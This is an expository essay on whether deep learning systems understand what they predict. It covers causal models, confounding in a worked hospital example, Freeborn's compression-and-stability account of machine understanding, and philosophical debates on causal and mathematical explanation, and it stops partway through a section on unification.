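# Prediction, causal models and understanding in deep learning

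## Prediction, intervention and causal models

Deep learning builds prediction systems from examples. A neural network trained on enough labelled photographs can identify cats in new ones, and a network trained on hospital records can estimate which patients will recover. Nobody gives either network an explanation of how the photographs or the recoveries came about. Such networks still often predict very well, which raises the question of whether they understand anything about what they predict.

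*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes two opposing reactions to deep learning systems. Some people think the systems could hardly do so much without genuine understanding, while others doubt they have any because they fail so oddly. Much of the sceptical case is that a system can learn that two things occur together without having any information about whether one causes the other. Anyone who wants to act on a prediction usually needs that information. The argument uses terms from machine learning and the mathematics of causation, and a small hospital example can illustrate both with numbers the reader can check by hand.

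### Fitting a function to examples

Supervised learning starts from examples that pair an input x, such as an image or a patient's measurements, with an output y, such as the label "cat" or whether the patient recovered. The system is a function f(x; θ), where θ is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the function's outputs are close to the recorded ones.

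A deep network builds its function in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results, usually max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Stacking layers of this kind produces a surface made of flat pieces joined along their edges, and with enough pieces it can approximate very complicated shapes. Freeborn thinks networks often do understand some things, but accepts that they are literally "sophisticated curve fitters".

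*Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017) contrasts this function-based approach with an older, model-based one. To find a dog and a hat in a photograph, a model-based system represents knowledge about dogs and hats and reasons from it, usually with logic or probability. A function-based system maps the pixels directly to the answer. According to Darwiche, the field was surprised by how many abilities that people associate with thought could be achieved by fitting functions, without an explicit model of the environment.

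A network with enough parameters can memorize its training data, so a close fit to those data is weak evidence that it will predict new cases well. Developers therefore hold back some of the data for testing and measure the network's error on them. A low test error is good evidence that the network has learned regularities that carry over to new cases. But the test cases normally come from the same source as the training cases, such as the same hospital in the same years, under the same doctors. Statistical learning theory guarantees good results, given enough data, when all the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) stress in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that this guarantee no longer holds once the conditions change.

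Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation of output to input stays the same, as when a hospital starts admitting older patients but the prospects at any given age don't change. In concept shift, the relation itself changes, as when a new drug improves prospects at every age. Neither is rare in practice. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn that institutions often cannot rely on the accuracy a vendor reports, because the developers worked with a different population or setting. They cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system widely used in hospitals. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of the patients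 who had sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

### Equations for causes

Some shifts simply happen. Others people bring about on purpose, by acting, and to predict the result of an action one needs a description of how the data arise. A structural causal model is such a description. It has one equation per variable, and each equation gives the way in which that variable's causes, together with chance, produce its value. The general form, in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), is

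Xᵢ := fᵢ(Pᵢ, Uᵢ)

where Pᵢ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of Xᵢ, and Uᵢ is a noise variable, independent of the other noise variables, that stands for everything outside the model. The sign ":=" marks an assignment. It runs one way only, from right to left, so that the causes fix the effect and never the reverse. The textbook compares the whole thing to a computer program that starts from random numbers and generates the data line by line. To get the model's graph, one draws a node for every variable and an arrow to it from each of its parents.

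Now take a hospital where half the patients are severe cases and half are mild. Its doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. With S for severity, T for treatment and R for recovery, the model has three lines:

- S := severe or mild, with equal chances
- T := treated with probability 0.8 if S is severe and 0.2 if S is mild
- R := recovered with a probability that depends on S and T: for severe patients 0.5 with treatment and 0.4 without, for mild patients 0.9 with treatment and 0.8 without

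The graph has the arrows S → T, S → R and T → R. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and recovery that would make the two correlate even if the treatment did nothing.

An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, do(T=treated) replaces the second line with "T := treated". Half the patients are still severe cases, and recovery still depends on severity and treatment in the same way. The only change is that treatment no longer depends on the doctors' assessment of severity. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) notes that the matching operation on the graph is to delete the arrows that point into the variable, in this case S → T.

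Intervening to treat a patient differs from observing that a patient received treatment. An observation selects cases from the existing population, where treatment still has its usual causes. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, open umbrellas are a good sign of rain, but closing them does not stop it.

### What the hospital's records show

Out of 1,000 patients, the model gives on average the following counts.

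| Patients | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (0.50) | 100 | 40 (0.40) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (0.90) | 400 | 320 (0.80) |
| All | 500 | 290 (0.58) | 500 | 360 (0.72) |

Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones (0.58 against 0.72), even though the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.1 for both severe and mild patients. This is because four in five of the treated patients were severe cases before treatment, as the table shows.

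To find out what would happen if the doctors treated everyone, one takes the recovery rate of treated patients within each severity group and weights it by that group's share of all patients. This is the adjustment formula:

P(R | do(T=t)) = P(R | T=t, severe) × P(severe) + P(R | T=t, mild) × P(mild)

Treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70, and treating no one gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. The misleading figures use the same four recovery rates but weight them by each group's share of the treated or untreated patients. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58 for the treated and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the untreated.

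The hospital example is invented, but medical researchers know the problem well and call it confounding by indication. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, simulated studies of intensive care to see how often researchers might judge a treatment useless or even harmful merely because sicker patients had received it. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) applies the adjustment formula to a standard real case, which compares open surgery for kidney stones with a procedure through a small puncture, with 350 patients in each group. The formula adjusts for stone size, which corresponds to severity in the hospital example.

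### Why the data cannot choose the weights

Splitting the data by every recorded variable can give the wrong answer. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, and "severe" now means a complication, recorded a week later, that affects 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones. The arrow between S and T then runs from T to S. Treatment and recovery no longer have a common cause, so the raw comparison is correct. The recovery rate would be 0.58 if everyone were treated and 0.72 if no one were, so the treatment does harm. S is now a mediator, a step on the way from treatment to outcome, and adjusting for it would remove from the estimate the harm that the treatment does by causing complications.

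The same table supports opposite advice, depending on which way an arrow points. The statistician Simpson made a closely related point in 1951, when he showed that the same figures can be paradoxical under one set of labels and unremarkable under another, as *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) recounts. Data from more patients would not show which model is right, since both generate the same table however large the sample. The computer scientist Pearl, who developed much of this mathematics, writes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that for a graph like the hospital's, with every pair of variables joined, the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumptions. The assumptions therefore have to come from outside the data. This is easy in the hospital, because everybody knows that doctors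 assess severity before they prescribe, but in other fields it can be the hardest part of the work.

Even with the right graph, the adjustment formula needs suitable data. If nobody recorded severity, we cannot adjust for it, and the data give only the unadjusted recovery rates of 0.58 and 0.72. If the doctors had treated every severe case, the recovery rate of untreated severe patients would be unknown, and no calculation could supply it. A randomised trial solves the first problem by actually carrying out the intervention. A coin toss decides who is treated, so severity no longer affects the decision, and the unadjusted recovery rates in the two groups are 0.70 and 0.60, apart from sampling error.

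### Accurate predictions and bad decisions

A network fitted only to the hospital's records of treatment and recovery would predict a 0.58 chance of recovery for a treated patient and 0.72 for an untreated one. Both figures are correct for the hospital as it now runs, so testing on held-out records would reveal no error. But they are a misleading guide to whom to treat. If the managers stopped all treatment because of them, recovery across the hospital would fall from 0.65 to 0.60. Treating everyone instead would cause concept shift, because treated patients would then recover at a rate of 0.70 and the network's 0.58 would be out of date.

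Giving the network severity as a further input would fix this fault. It would then fit all four recovery rates, which stay the same whatever the doctors decide. But it would fit the same four rates in the second story, where it would be a mistake to read them as the full effect of treatment. Because the network fits equally well in both stories, we can't tell from the fit which one is true and need other information to decide.

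Many deployed predictors do not take the treatment as an input, and Liu and colleagues find that this is the more common design. Such a model estimates the outcome from a person's characteristics and ignores what doctors, judges or caseworkers did in past cases. In the hospital example, it would give severe patients a 0.48 chance of recovery and mild patients 0.82. Each number averages over treated and untreated patients, so it would change if doctors treated a different share of that group. The benefit of treatment is 0.1 in both groups, so the difference in predicted recovery does not reflect a difference in benefit. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish choosing people by their risk from choosing them by the expected effect of helping them. They accept that choosing by risk can be defensible, for instance when an institution wants to help the neediest first, but it is a different aim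 and may do less good.

An accurate forecast can be the same whether a treatment helps or harms, as Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) show with an example in *2-Step Agent*. A patient's outcome equals a known characteristic x, plus the amount of treatment times its effect per unit, plus noise. In one world, past treatment averaged 1 and each unit adds 1 to the outcome. In the other, it averaged −1, on a scale where zero is just a reference point, and each unit subtracts 1. Past treatment contributed +1 on average in both worlds, so the best forecast in both is x + 1. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, meaning that among patients with a given forecast, the average outcome equals the forecast. But one more unit of treatment helps in the first world and harms in the second. The paper also shows that a fully rational doctor in the first world who wrongly believes that past treatment averaged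 −1 will see a correct forecast, infer that the treatment is harmful and withhold it. In this example, telling the doctor the true average is enough to correct the inference.

Checking accuracy after deployment may not reveal the damage either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that tries to spare dying cancer patients needless radiotherapy by reserving it for those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours respond better to radiation. The centre therefore withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped, and they die sooner. The model then separates long survivors from short ones even better than before, so the deployment would look like a success to anyone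 who monitored only that separation.

None of this yet settles whether the predictor understands recovery. That depends first on what understanding requires. Accounts differ over whether a dependable grasp of regularities is enough or whether one must also know what produces them. A second question is how much prediction alone can achieve. Many useful tasks involve no intervention, but Pearl's ladder of causation, which ranks questions in three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual), implies that no amount of observational data is enough to answer some of them. The third question, an engineering one, is whether people can build causal structure into a learning system, or whether the system can learn it, and from what kind of data.

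## What understanding adds to correct prediction

A clerk who has read the invented hospital's records can predict roughly how many of next month's treated patients will recover. Once that month's charts are in, the clerk knows how many did. Neither the prediction nor this knowledge explains why treated patients do worse than untreated ones. A manager who has worked out that the treated patients were sicker to begin with understands something the clerk does not, even if both would make the same prediction.

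The distinction is at least as old as Aristotle. On the philosopher Jonathan Lear's reading, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle held that a person with *episteme* (often translated as "knowledge") knows a thing and also grasps its cause or explanation. Philosophers still disagree about what understanding adds to knowledge. Some think it adds an explanation and others think it adds a skill. This matters for neural networks because a network might well have the skill without anything we would call an explanation.

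### Explanations, skills and useful falsehoods

Strevens (2013) argues in *No Understanding without Explanation* that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. This differs from understanding *that* it happens. You can know that the cat is on the mat without knowing how it got there.

Strevens holds that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation, not just knowing it. Suppose a reliable source tells you that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but you can't follow the derivation. On this view, you know a correct explanation of Kepler's laws but don't understand them. *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) describes a student who learns by rote where to draw the arrow for the force with which a slope pushes on a block. The student gets every exam question about slopes right but does not see why the arrow belongs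 there. Strevens proposes that grasping a property means being able to recognise instances of it, so a student with a firm grasp would also spot such forces in unfamiliar set-ups.

The explanation also has to be correct. Young-earth creationists believe that a great flood formed the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may grasp every part of this explanation, but they do not understand how the canyon formed. Strevens allows that people can understand a false theory, in the sense that they can use it to explain things. Historians of chemistry understand phlogiston theory, the abandoned idea that materials release a special substance when they burn, but the chemists who believed it did not understand burning.

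Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, thinks the demand for truth is too strict, because science relies on models that are literally false. Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, calls them "felicitous falsehoods" that are true enough for their purpose. For example, a review of a later book, also called *True Enough*, notes that astronomers may calculate orbits as if planets were points with no size. Strevens replies that such models express true claims indirectly. The ideal gas model sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero, which he takes to mean that those forces make no difference to the gas law the model explains. Treating a planet as a point would similarly mean that its size makes no difference to its orbit. On either view, approximating a curved world with flat pieces does not by itself prevent a network from providing understanding.

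Henk de Regt puts more weight on skill. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he argues that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. A theory is intelligible to scientists who can work with it, for instance by seeing roughly what it implies without an exact calculation. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), he describes understanding as the ability to generate predictions with a theory, and makes intelligibility the crucial condition instead of truth. Strevens objects to any version that requires people to construct the explanation themselves, because many people who understand the tides could never have worked out the explanation from gravitational physics.

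The philosopher Alison Hills (2016), whom Strevens lists among those who base understanding on abilities, ties the skill to a particular reason. If you understand that p is the case because of q, you can explain p, do the same in similar cases, and conclude that p when you learn that q. By this test, the hospital manager should be able to answer a related question, such as what would happen to the two recovery rates if doctors tossed a coin to decide whom to treat. The treated would then do better. Someone who had only memorised the sentence "sicker patients get the treatment" might have no answer.

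### Judging by outputs or by what is inside

A test score alone can't show which of these accounts a machine satisfies. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. EQUATION gets 76% of a test right because its formula ignores air resistance, while LOOK-UP gets 83%. If understanding were the same as the test score, LOOK-UP would understand falling objects better than EQUATION.

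Chen and colleagues call accounts of understanding "ability-based" if they say that it consists in performance, and "model-based" if they say that it consists in what is inside the system. An ability-based account can still favour EQUATION, because LOOK-UP has no answer for a time that is missing from its table. A model-based account has to require that the right contents also affect what the system does. If a person's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but the person kept misapplying it, we would hesitate to say that they understood it.

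Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, make a similar distinction between black-box models and gears-level models. A black-box model relates inputs to outputs, while a gears-level model also represents the parts in between and how they constrain each other. If a closed box has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other, anyone can predict after a few trials which way the wheel will turn. Someone who has seen the row of gears inside can also predict that adding one more would reverse the wheel, and knows where to look if it jams. The two models are equally accurate as long as nobody opens the box. By this standard, EQUATION is still close to a black box, because it relates time directly to distance. The parts in between are in the laws of motion from which the formula follows.

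### Freeborn's four criteria

Freeborn wants an account that could apply to a machine, so it requires neither consciousness nor the ability to put things into words. An agent system S systematically understands a property p of a target system T in so far as:

1. S contains a part M that works as an adequate model of some aspect of T.
2. M systematically tracks p without memorising it.
3. Bridge principles connect the terms of M to those of T.
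4. S can use M to derive p, at least approximately.

"Adequate" means good enough for the purpose, so idealised models qualify. Bridge principles connect the numbers in the model to the things they represent. For an image classifier, they include the procedure that turns a photograph into numbers and the rule that maps the highest-scoring output to a label such as "cat". Freeborn counts these procedures as part of the agent only if they are fixed before use, run automatically and contribute to the system's own competence. Without these conditions, a clever observer could attribute understanding to almost anything.

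The fourth criterion guards against the same mistake. Researchers often train a second program to detect information inside a trained network. If it succeeds, they have evidence that the information is there, but this does not show that the network's own system has derived anything from it. Tamir and Shech (2023), in *Machine Understanding and Deep Learning Representation*, earlier named similar signs of understanding, including reliable performance and well-structured representation. The ban on memorising is the hardest part to define exactly.

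### Compression and stability

Freeborn's measure of memorising comes from the theory of minimum description length, which treats learning as a way to shorten a message. Let D be the data and H a hypothesis about them. L(D) is the number of bits it takes to list the data in full, L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of what one must still add to recover the data from the hypothesis. The hypothesis compresses the data if

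L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Each pair's sum lies between 0 and 198, which fits into 8 bits, so the full list of sums takes 80,000 bits. A short program for addition might take 1,000 bits and reproduce the whole list. If the list contains 100 misprints, we also have to record each one, with 14 bits for its position and 8 for the wrong answer. That adds 2,200 bits, for a total of 3,200, which is still far below 80,000. A student who memorises the list saves nothing, because what they memorise is as long as the list, and they also learn every misprint. Freeborn, in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026), contrasts such a student with one who knows the rule for carrying digits and a third who can derive that rule from the way we write numbers.

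On this account, understanding requires compression, but compression is not enough, because a system can compress its training data with a rule that fails elsewhere. Suppose every cat in the training photographs sits on a sofa and no dog does. The rule "sofa means cat" compresses the labels very well but fails on a cat in a garden. The sofa is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change.

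So Freeborn adds a test of stability. Let ω be a situation, p̂(S, ω) the system's prediction of p in it, and π a change that should make no difference to p. The system should satisfy

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω))

for every situation in the intended domain and every such change π. In image classification, the changes might alter the background or the lighting. If we remove the sofa from the picture, the prediction should still be "cat".

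A program that answers "cat" to every photograph passes this test, so stability matters only when the predictions are also accurate. Somebody also has to decide which changes should make no difference. Freeborn accepts that this depends on one's interests, and wants the bridge principles to specify it. The choice is easy with cats and sofas, but with a poorly understood disease, nobody may know which features are irrelevant, which makes the test hard to set up. Chen and colleagues leave open whether tests of this kind already rely on assumptions about what a good internal model would contain, which would bring ability-based and model-based accounts closer in practice.

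### Degrees of understanding, from Brahe to Gauss

A system can save many bits or few, and its predictions can survive a wide range of changes or a narrow one. For Freeborn, understanding therefore comes in degrees, with pure memorising at one end. The history of planetary astronomy supplies the illustration:

- **Brahe** recorded the positions of the planets accurately and could predict the next ones by interpolation. Freeborn counts this as a little understanding.
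- **Kepler** derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, so that a few numbers replaced a long list.
- **Newton** showed that elliptical orbits follow from a force that weakens with the square of the distance.
- **Gauss** had a model in which the inverse square is itself no longer a brute fact. If an influence spreads evenly in all directions from a point, then at distance r it covers a sphere of area 4πr². At twice the distance it covers four times the area and is a quarter as strong.

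Compression and breadth account well for the first steps. Kepler's ellipse is much shorter than Brahe's tables, and Newton's law also covers comets and falling stones. The step to Gauss is harder to measure this way, because Gauss's law helps us explain the planetary orbits but predicts exactly the same ones as Newton's. One could still call it compression by counting other things that weaken with the square of the distance, such as light and electric attraction, but then the description of the orbits themselves is not compressed any further. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues more generally that the range and precision of someone's predictions only roughly measure how much they understand, and that science also requires the ability to explain.

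### Lookup tables, rule books and a thrown ball

The philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could imitate intelligence by looking up its replies in a series of tables and still understand nothing, as Chen and colleagues recount. In the extreme case, a table would hold a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. This table would fail Freeborn's second criterion because it compresses nothing, but it would pass the stability test because it would also have a good reply to a reworded question. Freeborn expects stable systems to have achieved some compression, and a complete table is an exception.

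Nobody could build the lookup table in Block's example. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that replies sensibly to almost anything people write must therefore have compressed a great deal. The example is still a good reason not to define understanding by performance alone, but it gives us little reason to suspect that real systems with that ability are just lookup tables.

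John Searle's Chinese Room is less clear-cut. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives messages in Chinese and works out suitable replies from a book of instructions. To people outside, the person seems to understand Chinese, but Searle argues that this is an illusion. A common response is that the person is only one component, and that the room as a whole understands. Freeborn's criteria allow the whole room to be treated as the agent, but whether it understands then depends on the book. If the book pairs each message with a reply, it is another lookup table. If it contains a compact model of Chinese that the person works through step by step, the whole room could meet all four criteria.

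Many readers will still feel that something is missing, and Chen and colleagues suggest that part of this intuition may come from the difference in experience between a Chinese speaker and the person with the book. Freeborn's account ignores experience, so it can't satisfy anyone who thinks understanding requires it. It also treats understanding the language and understanding the world as separate, so a room that understood Chinese grammar and usage might understand very little about the rivers or taxes that Chinese speakers discuss.

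A physicist catches a ball using some model in the brain of how balls move, without solving Newton's equations. The physicist can't write this model down. It works for throws that are a bit faster or higher than usual but would probably fail on the moon. Freeborn considers this real but tacit understanding. The physicist can also calculate the ball's path on paper, which is slower but works on the moon too.

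The accounts disagree about this case. Strevens allows that people can understand something without being able to put it into words. Someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may grasp why planets sometimes appear to move backwards but be unable to say why. That person has still grasped an explanation, whereas someone catching a ball only needs to anticipate where it will be. Neural networks are often in the same position as the catcher. Freeborn hypothesizes more broadly that their understanding is usually "fractured", meaning that it is real but limited to local patches.

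### A network that learns a torus

Freeborn tries the criteria on a small network and a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The function

F(x, y, z) = (2 − √(x² + y²))² + z² − 0.7²

gives every point in space a number, which is zero on the surface, negative inside the dough and positive everywhere else. In the middle of the dough, at (2, 0, 0), it is −0.49, and at the centre of the hole it is 3.51. The network receives the three coordinates of a point and has to output this number. It has two hidden layers of 64 units each and 4,481 parameters in total. Freeborn trained it for 5,000 rounds on 262,144 points, which form a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 across a cube around the doughnut.

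Each training example was one point with its number, and none indicated that the surface had a hole. Freeborn measured the genus, which is the number of holes through a surface, using marching cubes, a standard program that locates where the network's output is zero and covers those places with small triangles. The number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of triangles is the Euler characteristic, χ, and the genus of a single closed surface is (2 − χ)/2. A sphere has χ = 2 and genus 0. The learned surface was connected and closed, with χ = 0 and so genus 1, like the real torus.

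Freeborn concludes that the network has a structural understanding of the genus, because its model preserves this feature of the torus although nothing in the model represents "hole". This result is less surprising given that almost any network that fits the points reasonably well will keep the hole. The grid places about a dozen points across the thickness of the tube, and to close the hole, the network would have to output zero or less somewhere on the axis through its middle, where the correct value is never below 3.51. Still, the network is more than a lookup table, since it has only about one parameter for every 58 training points and also gives values for the points in between.

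A more serious problem is that the network never outputs a genus, and two consecutive footnotes in the paper are inconsistent about what computes it. In the first, marching cubes is a tool of the human investigator and not part of the agent system. In the second, the agent system derives the genus by running marching cubes and then the Euler calculation. If the first is right, the fourth criterion fails for the genus, because Freeborn counts only measurements that the deployed system runs. If the second is right, the criterion holds, but the system that understands includes geometry software that people wrote as well as the network.

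In Freeborn's defence, the software supplies only a method. It would report genus 0 for a network that had learned a sphere, so the information that this surface has a hole comes from the network. Freeborn also says that the whole pipeline, rather than the bare network, is often what understands, which fits the second footnote. This is a fair defence of the claim about the pipeline, but Freeborn also attributes the understanding to "the network", and that claim is too strong. With no help beyond reading the sign of its output, the network can only tell whether a given point lies inside the dough. Chen and colleagues recommend first stating whether a claim is about a trained system alone or about the system together with its tools.

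### An account without causes

The other main worry is that the criteria are too easy to meet, since they do not mention causes. Suppose a network predicts recovery in the hospital from severity and treatment. Recording whether each of 1,000 patients recovered takes 1,000 bits. An efficient code that uses the four recovery rates needs about 833 bits, plus about 28 to state the rates to two decimal places, so the network's model compresses the data. The model can also be stable under changes that should not matter, such as a different ward or bed number. But both points would be equally true in the second version of the story, where the treatment does harm, so the network could meet the criteria without containing anything that distinguishes a helpful treatment from a harmful one.

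Freeborn can reply that understanding is always of some particular property. On this view, the network understands how often patients with a given severity and treatment recover, but not what the treatment does to them. Freeborn also calls the account deliberately thin and does not claim that it is enough for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding. The reply is consistent, but it concedes much of the sceptic's point. Sceptics question whether a system that has learned only stable recovery rates understands recovery, and few of them doubt that networks can learn those rates.

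Freeborn sketches a stricter variety, causal understanding, without developing it. It would require the model to represent the probability of p under an intervention, P(p | do(X=x)), as well as the observed P(p | X=x). A test for causal understanding would change something that may affect p, such as who gets the treatment, and check that the prediction changes by the right amount. The stability test instead changes things that should not affect p and checks that the prediction stays the same.

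## Whether understanding has to be causal

Freeborn leaves causal understanding as a stricter variety, which a system may have or lack. Many sceptics would answer that when we ask *why* something happens, no other variety will do. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To understand why something happens is to grasp what it depends on.
2. That dependence is causal, and shows itself under intervention.
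3. A system fitted to input-output pairs represents only correlations.
4. So such a system does not understand why anything happens.

Most of the accounts of understanding described so far are compatible with some form of the opening premise, since explaining something usually involves saying what it depends on. The claim that this dependence must be causal is far more contentious, and philosophers argued about it long before deep learning. The claim about fitted systems differs in kind because it is about what particular machines contain.

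### The flagpole and its shadow

Philosophers came to argue that explanations must be causal partly because a theory that left causes out had failed. James Woodward's *Explanation* recounts that theory, in which Carl Hempel held that to explain something is to deduce it from a law of nature, usually together with some facts of the case. A flagpole and its shadow show the problem. Suppose the pole is 10 metres tall and the sun is about 27 degrees above the horizon, an angle whose tangent is 0.5. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow is the height of the pole divided by 0.5, or 20 metres. We can also start from the 20 metres, multiply by 0.5 and deduce that the pole is 10 metres tall. Both deductions are sound and use the same law, but only the first is an explanation, because the pole's height was set by whoever made it and not by its shadow.

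In *Flagpoles anyone?*, Woodward (2022) links the difference to what happens under intervention. If we saw two metres off the pole, the shadow shrinks to 16 metres. If we put up a barrier that keeps the sun off the pole, the shadow disappears but the pole stays the same height. According to interventionism, the theory Woodward published in 2003, X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must not affect Y except through X, which makes it broadly the same as Pearl's do(X=x). Nobody has to carry it out, since the definition concerns what would happen if somebody did.

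Woodward also holds that an explanation has to let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, such as how long the shadow would be if the pole were 8 metres tall. The hospital manager, unlike the clerk, can answer such questions about the recovery rates.

Philosophers who focus on mechanisms ask for more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out that a trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. By these philosophers' standard, a network could represent the right causal relation and still fall short if it left out the mechanism. The same entry says that Strevens's theory treats every explanation of why something happens as causal, at least in an extended sense, while interventionists can allow for non-causal explanations.

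### Physics without causes

Bertrand Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, denied that the most successful sciences contain causes, though we would expect to find them there if all understanding were causal. He found "merely a formula" in the motion of bodies that attract each other by gravity. Given their positions and velocities at one instant, we can calculate their positions at any other instant, earlier or later. The future fixes the past in exactly the same sense that the past fixes the future, so nothing in the formula marks one state as the cause and another as the effect.

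Russell thought everyday causal laws were too vague for an advanced science. A penny in the slot of a ticket machine produces a ticket, unless an earthquake upsets the machine first. To get a law without exceptions, we would have to include the whole environment in the cause, and that cause would almost certainly never recur.

Norton (2003), in *Causation as Folk Science*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of physics. He poses a dilemma for anyone who believes that cause and effect govern all of nature. If this belief rules anything out, it has often been wrong. People once insisted that causes cannot act at a distance, and then had to accept for a long time that gravity did. They also insisted that causes fix their effects, but in standard quantum theory an atom of radium-221 has an even chance of decaying in the next 30 seconds, and even a complete description of the present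 doesn't allow a better prediction. If the belief rules nothing out, calling a science causal adds no information about the world.

Norton's best-known example needs only Newton's mechanics. A small mass rests on top of a frictionless dome, whose shape is such that gravity gives a mass at distance r from the top an outward acceleration of √r, in suitable units. One solution of Newton's equation is that the mass stays at r = 0 for ever. Another is that it stays there until some moment T and then moves according to

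r(t) = (t − T)⁴ / 144

Differentiating twice gives an acceleration of (t − T)²/12, which equals √r. The solution works for any T and in any direction, so the mass can sit still for a month and then slide off without anything having set it in motion. The theory does not give even a probability for when this will happen.

Norton still allows talk of causes. He compares them with caloric, the fluid that early chemists identified with heat. Heat behaves like a conserved fluid when it spreads along a metal bar, and the comparison fails only where heat turns into work or work into heat. He thinks causes are real to the same degree as caloric. A related view, neo-Russellianism, holds that causation exists at higher levels but not in fundamental physics. PhilPapers' *Causal Eliminativism* adds that Russell later became more accepting of causal terms in science.

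Woodward replies to Russell's followers that causal direction comes from the conditions to which laws apply, not from the laws themselves. The laws of electromagnetism allow an accelerating charge to cause a wave that spreads outward, but they also allow a wave converging from all sides to cause a charge to move. The laws alone therefore don't determine whether the charge or the wave is the cause. We rarely see converging waves because they would require many independent sources to be precisely coordinated.

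This dispute does little to show that a network that predicts recovery in a hospital understands recovery. Norton thinks causal talk works well in settings like hospitals, so he would agree that a network with no causal information is missing something there. The objection has more force against the general premise. A physicist who can derive the orbits of the planets surely understands them, even if the equations don't label anything as a cause. A defender of the premise can say that the physicist also knows how the orbits would change if the Sun were heavier. That is a good answer, but it relies on knowing what would happen if things were different, rather than on the laws themselves describing causes.

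### Bridges, strawberries and knots

In 1735 the mathematician Leonhard Euler considered whether anyone could walk around Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. The bridges joined four areas of land. A walker who passes through an area uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. An area with an odd number of bridges must therefore be the start or the end of the walk, so the walk is possible only if there are at most two such areas. Königsberg had four, one with five bridges and three with three each, which is why nobody ever managed the walk.

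Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, uses this and other cases to argue against the view that all scientific explanation is causal. A mother fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by three. People fail to untie a trefoil knot, the simplest knot in a closed loop, because no movement of the loop in three dimensions will undo it. We could also imagine a causal explanation of why nobody had completed the walk in Königsberg, such as a gunman who shot at anyone on the bridges, but somebody might have slipped past him. Euler's argument shows that nobody could have completed the walk, even if the laws of nature were different.

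According to Lange, these explanations work by showing that the failure was more inevitable than any cause could make it, though they may also mention causes. The mother's having 23 strawberries and three children may well be among the causes of her failure, but the explanation does not work by describing what those causes can bring about.

Lange's account has a problem similar to the one with the flagpole. Suppose a mother divided her strawberries evenly among three children. It follows, with the same mathematical necessity, that she did not have 23. But her success does not explain why, since the number she had depends on how many she picked or bought. Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that Lange's account misses the direction of explanation in each of his examples. Their objection counts against his theory of how the explanations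 work, but it gives no reason to doubt that Euler explained something.

### Unification, and understanding without explanation

Philip Kitcher connects understanding with unification. As Khalifa explains in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Kitcher thinks we have to judge an explanation by how it fits into a systematic picture of nature, rather than by itself. On his view, a good explanation is an instance of a pattern that we can use many times. For example, one pattern in medicine is that an outside agent enters a cell by some pathway and disrupts the cell's function. We can explain many diseases by filling in different agents and pathways. Michael Friedman similarly thought that we understand the world better when we reduce the number of separate phenomena we have to accept.

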